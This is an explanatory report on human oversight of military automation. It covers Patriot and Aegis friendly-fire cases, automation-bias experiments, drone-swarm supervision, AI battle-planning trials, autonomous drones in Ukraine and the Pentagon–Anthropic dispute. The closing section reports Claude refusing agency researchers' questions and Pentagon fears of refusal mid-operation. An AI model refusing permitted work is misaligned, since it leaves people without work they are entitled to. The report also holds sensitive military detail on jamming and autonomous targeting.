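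The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, so unlike the overseer of a very fast weapon, they had time to decide against firing. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if a real missile had been heading for their radar.

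The Royal Air Force's recommendations mostly addressed its own part in the failure. It called for crews to test their aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off, for engineers to make the cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure, and for planners to coordinate airspace more closely. The Ministry reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

### The F/A-18 and the problem of too many friends

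In April 2003 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, attributed this shootdown to a different misclassification, in which the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't specify the battery's firing mode, so it's unclear from the summary whether an operator approved the shot or failed to stop it.

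The panel also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the Patriot had been tracking his jet by mistake.

The panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a rare error could make a "missile" label unreliable. If *F* is the number of friendly sorties, *e* the chance that the system mistakes one for a missile, and *M* the number of real missiles, all of which it detects, then the share of its missile labels that are wrong is:

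*F* × *e* / (*F* × *e* + *M*)

If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile labels alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would make fewer than one label in 200 wrong. The panel thought that a largely automatic procedure, run by operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. It was poorly suited to a war in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

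The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended several changes, including repairing the IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and changing the Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

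More human control might not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew already had a minute to decide and could have held their fire. Without the missing identification codes or a better picture of the airspace, they would have had no new reason to doubt the system's classification of the aircraft, even if they had been required to confirm the shot a second time.

### Opposite mistakes, with a person in charge of both

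The *Vincennes* crew disregarded mostly sound machine data, while the Tornado's attackers accepted a wrong classification. A person, a procedure or a machine did most to determine the outcome at different steps:

| Step | *Vincennes* | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| First label | Procedure: treat aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies | Machine: the computer matches the jet's descent to a missile |
| Identification | Person and machine: the supervisor links a stray reply to the airliner | Machine: the jet's faulty transponder sends no reply |
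| Cross-check | Person: officers trust spoken reports over their displays | Procedure: the battery lacks IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters |
| Permission | Person: an admiral agrees by radio | Procedure: standing rules allow self-defence |
| Launch | Person: the captain turns a key | Person: the crew fires |

The contrast between the two cases is less clear than it first appears. The officers on the *Vincennes* relied on the spoken reports without looking at the Aegis altitude, and their mistake had started with a real but misplaced electronic signal. In Kuwait, people had written the overly broad criteria and left the codes unloaded long before the computer misclassified the jet.

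Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Tornado shootdown more likely, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. A crew needs a way to find out which source is wrong, such as a second sensor, a working link to another unit or a colleague who checks the display before repeating a report.

Both launches met a formal requirement for human authority, and Rogers also had an admiral's approval. The requirement determined who made the decision, but it did not give that person accurate information in either case.

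### The *Gettysburg* in 2024

A recent case shows how assuming that identification equipment is working can mislead people. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the navy's 152-page investigation. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system also had faults, which the strike group had done little to address. The ship's crew wrongly believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone also marked the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

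Commanders recognised the danger too late to save the first jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and word of possible friendly fire spread. But the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human failures: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. The published findings also document failures of automated identification and data sharing, but provide no evidence that a computer decided to fire.

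### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are good evidence of how control can fail, but they don't reliably show how often it does. Because investigators work backwards from a disaster, small errors look more decisive than they would if the missile had missed. The armed forces also investigated their own conduct in these cases. Fogarty had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor a record of what the captain's displays showed, and the navy blacked out many of the *Gettysburg* conclusions.

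The reports occasionally describe ordinary operations. In the month before the *Vincennes* shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. In early June one airliner obeyed a frigate's order to turn and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Few people would have heard of this near-collision if investigators had not been explaining the later shootdown.

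The Patriot figures have a similar gap. There were two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. If the nine missile engagements are counted too, two of eleven engagements were mistakes. Neither rate shows how often the computer labelled a friendly jet as a missile and an operator correctly refused to fire, or how often an operator doubted a correct label. Without those numbers, the accidents alone can't show whether the people supervising the Patriot made it safer.

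## Experiments on people supervising machines

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count how often people correctly overrule a machine. They give people a task and an adviser, deliberately make some of the advice wrong, and record who follows it.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can lead to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong output, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

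*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from an experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

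Participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether its answer was right.

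In the nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But the group with the most background included few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The figures also include people who switched to a right answer, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than how often it misled people.

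The West Point study comes closer to measuring mistakes. For their main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. Those percentages are low partly because the AI was right in many of the trials. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

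Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched almost equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, so only about 524 trials would have included AI advice of any kind, and the researchers counted 516. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

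The study doesn't establish that military training made the cadets more careful. They were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of a West Point education from existing differences between people who go there and people who don't.

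The result is also hard to apply to a real crew because about half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to field such an inaccurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels has little reason to check the next one carefully, so the cadets' 8 per cent could be too low for a crew that has come to trust its equipment.

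### How many machines one person can direct

An operator who supervises several machines has less time to check each one. Roboticists use a measure called fan-out, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, to estimate how many she can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

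fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an operator can leave a drone alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds to give it new instructions. Her fan-out, the number of drones she can control at once, is (90 + 10) / 10, or 10. She spends 10 seconds on each drone in turn and gets back to the first just as its 90 seconds run out.

This works only if the drones need her at evenly spaced times. If three need her at once, the last one waits 20 seconds. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution) and she deals with the drones in the order they call, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 20 seconds with ten drones and about 7 seconds with six. A drone that is photographing rooftops only loses time while it waits. But a drone that attacks after 12 seconds unless she objects may do so before she has looked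 at its target.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that she also has to remember what each robot is doing and what it can do, so interactions take longer as the number of robots grows. If each interaction takes 15 seconds instead of 10, the fan-out drops from ten to seven.

An operator's trust in her drones also affects how well she can supervise them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds but a nervous operator checks it after 40, she can manage only five drones. If she leaves it for 140 seconds, it needs help for the last 50. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and performance fell further below the theoretical maximum as operators' estimates moved further from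 how long the robots could actually work alone.

In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. The queueing example suggests one reason. With ten drones, the operator is idle about 17 per cent of the time, because sometimes all the drones are working. An eleventh drone would therefore get some extra work done, although every drone would wait longer on average. The extra work is worth the longer waits when robots are surveying an area, as they were in the simulations, but not when they carry weapons, because it doesn't make up for a mistaken attack that the operator was too late to stop.

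She can direct many more drones if she instructs them in groups. If one 10-second instruction serves five drones, and the group can then operate without her for 90 seconds, she can direct ten groups, or 50 drones. But she now has only 10 seconds for each group of five. If one drone starts to mistake tractors for tanks, she won't see that on a display that reads "group 3, searching". *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments, which found that group control was necessary for large teams but made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual machines.

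### One person and a hundred robots

The best-known field test of group control took place in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) firmly concludes that one person can. Its evidence comes from an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which two trained "swarm commanders" worked in shifts, each directing a mix of small aircraft and ground vehicles around a mock town.

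The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. She could start a plan that the team had prepared and rehearsed in simulation, or choose a tactic such as surveying a building. A program called the dispatcher could then pick suitable robots nearby and turn the tactic into instructions for each. The robots planned their own routes, and a fresh robot could automatically replace one whose battery was low. The commander therefore gave far fewer instructions than there were robots.

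Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload continuously by combining measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity with a model of visual demands. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, and the commanders still completed their missions. This figure doesn't show when the overload occurred. Over an hour, 3.2 per cent is about two minutes, which would matter far more if the robots had just found the enemy than if they were flying home.

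The exercise had no smaller swarm for comparison, and the team that built the system also evaluated it. The robots could recognise things unusually easily, because printed tags on walls and boxes stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. The commanders showed they could keep a swarm busy, but the exercise didn't require them to notice when a robot mistook a civilian for a fighter, which is the kind of error that matters most with an armed swarm.

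The result still challenges older research. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies had found adding ground robots raised the operator's workload and often reduced overall performance. Aircraft may be easier to supervise because they meet fewer obstacles, such as kerbs. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams gave a more cautious view than her paper's answer, calling the work a first step towards getting more data, not a final solution.

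Swarms also change size during a mission when the enemy shoots drones down or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 civilians seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

After a small reduction in the swarm, participants tended to report a higher workload than when its size stayed the same, as if they still felt the effort of watching the larger swarm. Small increases tended to leave workload the same or lower. With changes of eight drones or more, these differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after reductions. A commander who receives eight more drones may therefore be least reliable just after they arrive. The evidence for this is thin, because the task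 was brief and software could often report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### Machine-made plans

The U.S. Air Force has tested machines in a job closer to the commander's own, working out what to do. In three trials in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, software companies and an Air Force team built planning tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The main published results were:

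| Trial | With machines | People alone | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Baseline | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Officially "on par", but a general said that some machine plans wouldn't work |
| DASH-3 | Plans in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97 per cent valid for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

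The Air Force, which wanted to develop the tools, ran the trials and judged the results itself. Its interest in the outcome doesn't necessarily mean the figures are wrong.

In DASH-1, battle managers handled one scenario without the new software and then a similar one with it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Practice on the first scenario may explain part of the improvement. A better design would have had half the participants use the software first.

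In DASH-2, the task was to choose a weapon for each target. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that one tool gave valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the machines made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed the errors on developers having only two weeks to build the tools, and expected later versions to do better.

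The DASH-3 figures compare the best of several tools with people in general, so the machines' win is less decisive than it looks. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives no validity figure for the other tools. The winning tool also had other advantages, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Its developer had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that the software could process them. The people had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One of them had only two years' training.

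The result suggests that a machine with well-prepared data can plan better than tired, rushed people in an unfamiliar situation, and wars often produce such conditions. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff working on familiar problems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing possible plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

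The Air Force has continued the experiments. Early results from a follow-up in May 2026 again showed faster decisions, though analysts were still working through the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Edwards reported another trial that September (2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

### Giving instructions is easier than correcting them

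Faster planning can produce more options than people can check. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. If an officer needed 30 seconds to check a solution, she would spend two and a half hours on one problem and 50 hours on all of them. In practice she would look at the few that the software ranked highest. She would still make the final choice, but the software's ranking would already have eliminated nearly all the alternatives.

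Checking is also harder when the errors are subtle. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said this had increased her trust in it. Her reaction is reasonable if she has time to find and fix the other 20%, but if she is choosing among plans while missiles are in the air, she may have to guess which part is wrong.

Once a plan is under way, an operator must also notice that something has gone wrong, work out why, and get a correction to the right machine before it acts. Fan-out counts how many machines one operator can keep working, OFFSET measured how hard the commanders worked, and DASH scored plans that nobody had to carry out. A good result on any of these doesn't show that an operator can make corrections quickly and accurately.

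Researchers could test how well people correct machines by having a crew supervise 50 simulated drones for several hours, giving one drone an outdated boundary, and timing how long the crew takes to notice and stop it. The fault would have to be rare, as in real service, because people who expect one every few minutes will look for it. Repeating the test with 10 drones would show how much the larger swarm slows the crew.

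Even that experiment would leave out much of what makes combat difficult. Experimenters can tire and hurry their participants but can't ethically make them fear for their lives. They can hire a team to play the enemy, but a real enemy has months to study a system's habits and strong reasons to hide what it has learned. Developers also choose the problems in their own trials, and naturally pick ones their tools can attempt. Armies that already field drone swarms could supply some of the missing evidence by recording every intervention, including those that prevented an accident.

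## Autonomous systems in current wars and armed forces

News reports call a drone autonomous when it holds its course without a pilot, and also when it chooses whom to attack. To see how much control machines have taken over, it helps to separate five jobs in an attack:

- Navigation is reaching the area and staying on course.
- Target recognition is working out that a shape is a tank.
- Target selection is choosing to attack that tank.
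- Permission to fire is the decision that the attack may go ahead.
- Task assignment is deciding which machine does what.

There is good evidence from 2025 and 2026 that machines are taking over navigation, especially in the last part of an attack. The evidence that they are taking over recognition and task assignment is weaker. Most users of these weapons say that humans still select targets and approve attacks, but this is hard for outsiders to check.

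### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Ukraine is the main source of evidence because drones do so much of the fighting there. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. The two figures measure different things, and Fedorov gave his while arguing for a new "Army of Robots".

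A small attack drone usually depends on one radio link that carries the pilot's commands and another that sends back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. The defenders have an advantage because the drone gets closer to their jammers as it flies away from its pilot. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power:

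jammer's strength / pilot's strength = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise is 400 (20²) times stronger than the pilot's commands. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the target.

Drones can also lose contact with their operators without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the fighting for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, described this problem to Business Insider, and UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором* includes his account.

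Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function that Zhluktenko calls "target lock". The pilot finds a target on the video, decides to attack it and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target. Manufacturers also sell this function separately. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* describes the TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that fits several kinds of drone.

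The pilot recognises the target, selects it and authorises the attack before the link fails. The machine then only steers, much as a homing missile does, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

Once the drone is steering itself to the target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 200 metres in about 7 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change. If the link fails 2 kilometres out, the drone flies alone for 72 seconds. In that time, a truck it is targeting could pull up beside a bus full of civilians, or the truck's crew could climb out with their hands up. A pilot still in control could see this and turn the drone away, but the software would keep following the truck. It might also follow the wrong vehicle if smoke hid the truck and a similar one drove past.

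Besides onboard guidance, both armies counter jamming with drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable as they fly. The cable carries commands and video without radio, so the pilot stays in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

Some Ukrainian drones can also fly the whole route by themselves, comparing their camera's pictures with stored satellite maps. Even so, Zhluktenko says every system now on the battlefield has a human very much in the loop. He knows the work first-hand, though he can't have seen how every unit operates.

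Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along their planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the kind of target in advance. It is unclear from Ukraine's statement whether anyone had also marked particular aircraft before the signal was lost. If nobody had, the drones also recognized and selected the aircraft they hit.

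### Swarms in combat and in demonstrations

Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war because people routinely apply it to large attacks by Russian Shahed drones. A hundred drones that each follow a preset route can overwhelm a city's defences without coordinating in flight.

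Ukraine uses fairly small groups of drones at the front. Glavcom's *Україна стала полігоном для роїв дронів зі ШІ*, which summarises a report in The Times, puts the smallest at two attack drones and one spotter. With software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, operators can reportedly send out eight or more drones that find and hit targets by themselves. In tests of larger groups, at least six companies elsewhere in Europe have had one operator direct up to 18 drones, and American contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100. The Pentagon wants a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500.

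Russia claims to have used larger swarms in combat. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* quotes an article in the Russian Defence Ministry's magazine. The article claims that in February 2026, groups of 20 to 30 Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, used AI to divide themselves into scouts, decoys and attackers. These swarms supposedly overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 per cent. The figure means little without an explanation of how overload was measured, and the ministry had an obvious interest in making the swarms sound effective.

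The claim about Swarmer's software seems to conflict with Zhluktenko's statement that people remain in the loop. Both could be true if the drones find targets and a person approves them before the attack, or if Zhluktenko counts a person who only chooses the search area as being in the loop. The company gains from making its software sound independent, and Glavcom gives no test results for how well the software recognises targets.

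Auterion, which makes drone software, demonstrated a more limited kind of swarm on a farm in Maryland. A Bloomberg reporter watched, and her account appears in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026). Five small drones took off towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator marked five places on the tank in an image from the lead drone's camera, then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with dummy bombs full of chalk.

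| Job | Ukrainian drone with target lock | Auterion's demonstration | Squadron with Swarmer's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot, then machine if the link fails | Machine for the last 200 metres | Machine, reportedly |
| Recognition | Pilot | Operator | Machine, reportedly |
| Selection | Pilot | Operator | Machine, reportedly |
| Permission | Pilot | Operator, once for all five drones | Unclear |
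| Task assignment | People | Operator marks one point for each drone | Unclear |

Although Auterion organised the demonstration and nobody was defending the tank, it shows how one approval can cover several weapons. That works well when all five weapons are aimed at one tank that the operator can see clearly. If 18 drones find 18 different targets, one button could approve them all, but experiments on supervising machines suggest that the operator would struggle to check each target in time.

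### American targeting software

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the American military's best-known targeting software and works at an earlier stage of an attack. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Officers are supposed to select the targets and approve the attacks.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for managing battles, supporting decisions and targeting. An AI agent is a program that can carry out a task in several steps, using other software. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Another official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. According to the same report,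 the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to envisage AI starting actions while people monitor it.

Suppose one agent identifies a missile launcher in a satellite photograph. A second looks for civilian buildings nearby, a third lists the aircraft within range, and a fourth drafts the strike request. An officer then reads a document in which every part seems to support the rest. If the "launcher" is really a crane, the later agents' agreement doesn't protect against the error, because their work, however careful, relies on the first agent's identification.

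The officer can still reject the request, so the Pentagon's description could be accurate. But the description doesn't show how much her judgement affects the outcome. Assessing that would require figures such as how long officers spend on each proposal, how many they reject, and how often they look at the original photograph.

The Pentagon also wants commanders to be able to direct groups of drones by speaking to them. In January 2026 it opened a competition, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that turns plain-language orders into instructions for many machines. Such software would do much of the task assignment and some of the interpretation that staff officers do now.

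A commander might say, "Watch the bridge from both sides, tell me if any armour crosses, and stay south of the railway." One program would turn her speech into text, a language model would extract the task, the place, the event to report and the boundary, and a third program would choose the drones and plan their routes. In the OFFSET trial, by contrast, the swarm commander picked from tactics the team had already prepared, so the software had less to interpret.

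The software could transcribe her words incorrectly, or there could be two bridges. Even a correct transcription might not serve her purpose. If she wants to know whether tanks are about to reach a village, she would also want to hear about tanks fording the river a kilometre upstream. A staff officer who knew her purpose would probably report them, but software that followed only her words might not.

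The software could show her its plan before the drones move, just as Grant learned that Sherman had understood him by asking for a plan in reply. But she would need time to read the plan, and saving time is a major reason for giving orders by voice.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each of which directs forces in a region or for a particular task. It created the most recent one, for space, in 2019.

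The command was still a plan in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November from Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. Under the memo, the Pentagon would choose a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and the command would reach its first operational stage by 1 October. The Pentagon had approved the command's mission, but a new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

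The plan mainly changes who develops and supplies autonomous weapons. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, summarises the founding memo in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*. He writes that the command will have its own staff, budget and purchasing powers, and will create careers for specialists in these systems. It will support the existing regional commands. If a drone unit went to the Pacific, the new command would have bought its drones, but the admiral in charge there would normally decide where it fought.

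U.S. Special Operations Command already works in roughly this way. It has its own budget and buys its own equipment, but regional commanders usually direct its units abroad. It can also run a mission itself if the president or defense secretary orders it to. The new command's mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could allow a similar role. Congress could also change the plan.

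The new command could greatly influence how weapons behave even if it never directs an attack. Someone has to decide what a drone does when its link fails, how long it waits for a veto and which limits an operator can change. If the command writes those decisions into its contracts, the admiral in the Pacific will receive drones with many of the choices already made.

### What a supplier can still control

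The supplier of a weapon's software may continue to affect what the weapon does after the sale, whereas an army that buys an artillery shell can fire it without the manufacturer's help.

An update to a drone's tracking software may help it recognise more vehicles, or make it confuse two that the old version could tell apart. The army can test each version before using it, but delaying an update is also risky because the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage.

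A supplier can also limit how customers use its product. If the limit is only in a contract, the customer can break it and face a lawsuit, but a limit in the software may block the use itself. The expired licence that stopped the U.S. Air Force's flying orders in 1996 was a software limit, though nobody had intended it to interfere with an operation.

Finally, a weapon may depend on a service that the supplier runs. The Hornet needs Starlink, which SpaceX owns. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that in 2022 he refused an emergency request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. The attack needed the cooperation of someone outside Ukraine's chain of command.

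### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over limits of this kind reached the courts. It involved Anthropic, which makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The facts below come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws in early March. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

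The Pentagon argues that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, without extra limits from a company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, which could lead to deaths. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty that a military can't accept in software it relies on.

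Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to particular operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

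On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic's limits on Claude's use existed only in its contracts. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't change the model or shut it down after delivery. To update it, Anthropic had to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies tested first. On these facts the restriction was an institutional control, because officials could have broken it without Anthropic's knowledge.

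In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access afterwards. This is a claim about technical control, because a tendency to refuse certain requests would remain in the model wherever the Pentagon installed it.

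Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account, describes two pieces of evidence that the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The California ruling makes both look less serious. It describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic's prompt work to fix the problem. It also describes what may be the same dispute over an operation, in which an unnamed executive raised a question and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

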